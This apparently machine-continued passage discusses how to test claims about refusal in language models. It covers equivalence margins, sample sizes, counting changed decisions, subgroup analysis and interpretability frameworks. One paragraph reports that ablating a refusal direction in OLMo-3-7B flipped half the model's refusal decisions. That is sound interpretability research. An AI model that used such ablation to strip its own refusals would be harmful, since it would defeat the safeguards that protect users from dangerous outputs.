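The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.86 points, or about −1.1 to 2.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. It also includes a loss of two points, so the data do not justify saying that the early exit is "within one point" of the full network.

That claim requires an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the researchers would treat as unimportant. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends declaring the margin before testing, then running two one-sided tests, one against a loss larger than the margin and one against a gain larger than it. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. Here that interval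 runs from about −0.81 to 2.01 points, so the early exit fails at a margin of one point, narrowly fails at two and passes at three.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. A margin that large would be hard to defend for refusals of dangerous requests.

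Singh's formula for the number of inputs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ is the share of inputs on which only one version is right. With $p_d = 0.074$ and $m = 0.01$, this gives about 4,600 requests. Singh describes this as giving an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, which lowers the chance to about 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 6,300 requests. If the true difference were 0.6 points, the researchers would need about 28,600.

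### Which decisions changed?

The share of decisions that changed is a better measure of whether the model had decided than the accuracy gap, in which changes in opposite directions cancel. Because there are only two possible decisions, the two versions differed on exactly the 74 requests that one got right and the other got wrong. The early exit therefore changed 7.4% of decisions, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 9%. If the researchers had promised at least 95% agreement, these results would refute the claim, even though they do not establish whether the accuracies are within one point.

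Such cancellation is common. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 cases. Accuracy was identical in 145 cases, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that removing more of the last layers changed accuracy only modestly but significantly increased the share of changed answers.

It happens with refusals too. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at a single layer of OLMo-3-7B, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. The net rise was 16 points, but the model's decision changed on half of the 100 requests. It refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed no decisions.

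The researchers also need results for subgroups, because the changes may be concentrated in a few kinds of request. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning image classifiers did the most harm on images that were already difficult. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are borderline and account for 50 of the 74 changes. The early exit then agrees with the full network on 97% of clear requests but only 50% of borderline ones, which is no better than chance.

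Newly answering a harmful request is also a different kind of error from newly refusing a harmless one, so a study should report the two separately. It should name the important subgroups in advance and include enough requests in each. With 100 borderline requests, for example, an agreement rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%.

### Two frameworks from November 2026

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for explaining how networks work, plus a preliminary one about measurement. They correspond closely to parts of this design:

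| Principle | In the refusal study |
|---|---|
| Results depend on how one measures them | Compare definitions of refusal and types of head |
| The chosen object of study is itself a hypothesis | Test other layers and tokens, not only the last token at layer 12 |
| Information in a network may not be used | Patch the refusal direction |
| Knowing that a part matters doesn't reveal its role | Patch harmfulness and refusal separately |
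| Knowing the parts' roles doesn't reveal how they are organised | Compare single with joint removal |
| An explanation should say what stays the same elsewhere | Repeat the study on new requests and models |

Hu and colleagues support the need for joint removal with an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not recover during the delay before the movement.

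The principles specify no margins or sample sizes, and they form a cycle that researchers can enter at any point. They are also meant to produce a fuller explanation than the refusal claim requires. The study could show that layers 13 to 32 are not needed for this decision without explaining how the first 12 layers produce it.

Su and Zhang's framework is closer to the claims in the table. Its *encoding*, *decodability* and *use* correspond closely to presence, readability and use, and Su and Zhang prove that encoding doesn't guarantee decodability. For example, if $M$ is normally distributed around zero and the representation contains only $M^2$, the representation carries information about the size of $M$ but not its sign, so no reader can predict $M$ with a smaller average squared error than always guessing zero.

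This framework doesn't cover two parts of the refusal claim. Su and Zhang define use for the classifier as a whole, so changing a request's harmfulness could show that the model uses harmfulness, but not that it does so through layer 12. They also don't define dispensability, the part of the claim about later layers.

### If only a plot is available

A researcher could fairly write, "In a PCA plot of layer 12, requests that the model refused lie apart from requests that it answered." The researcher should also state whether the requests had matched wording and, if they measured the separation in the full space, include the score.

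*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering and ablation, but it describes these experiments as testing the "representational relevance" of refusal directions, not as establishing that the directions cause refusal. A plot alone justifies a weaker claim, though a researcher who has only a plot can still write, "The model may use this difference to decide whether to refuse, but we have not tested this or whether it needs the later layers."
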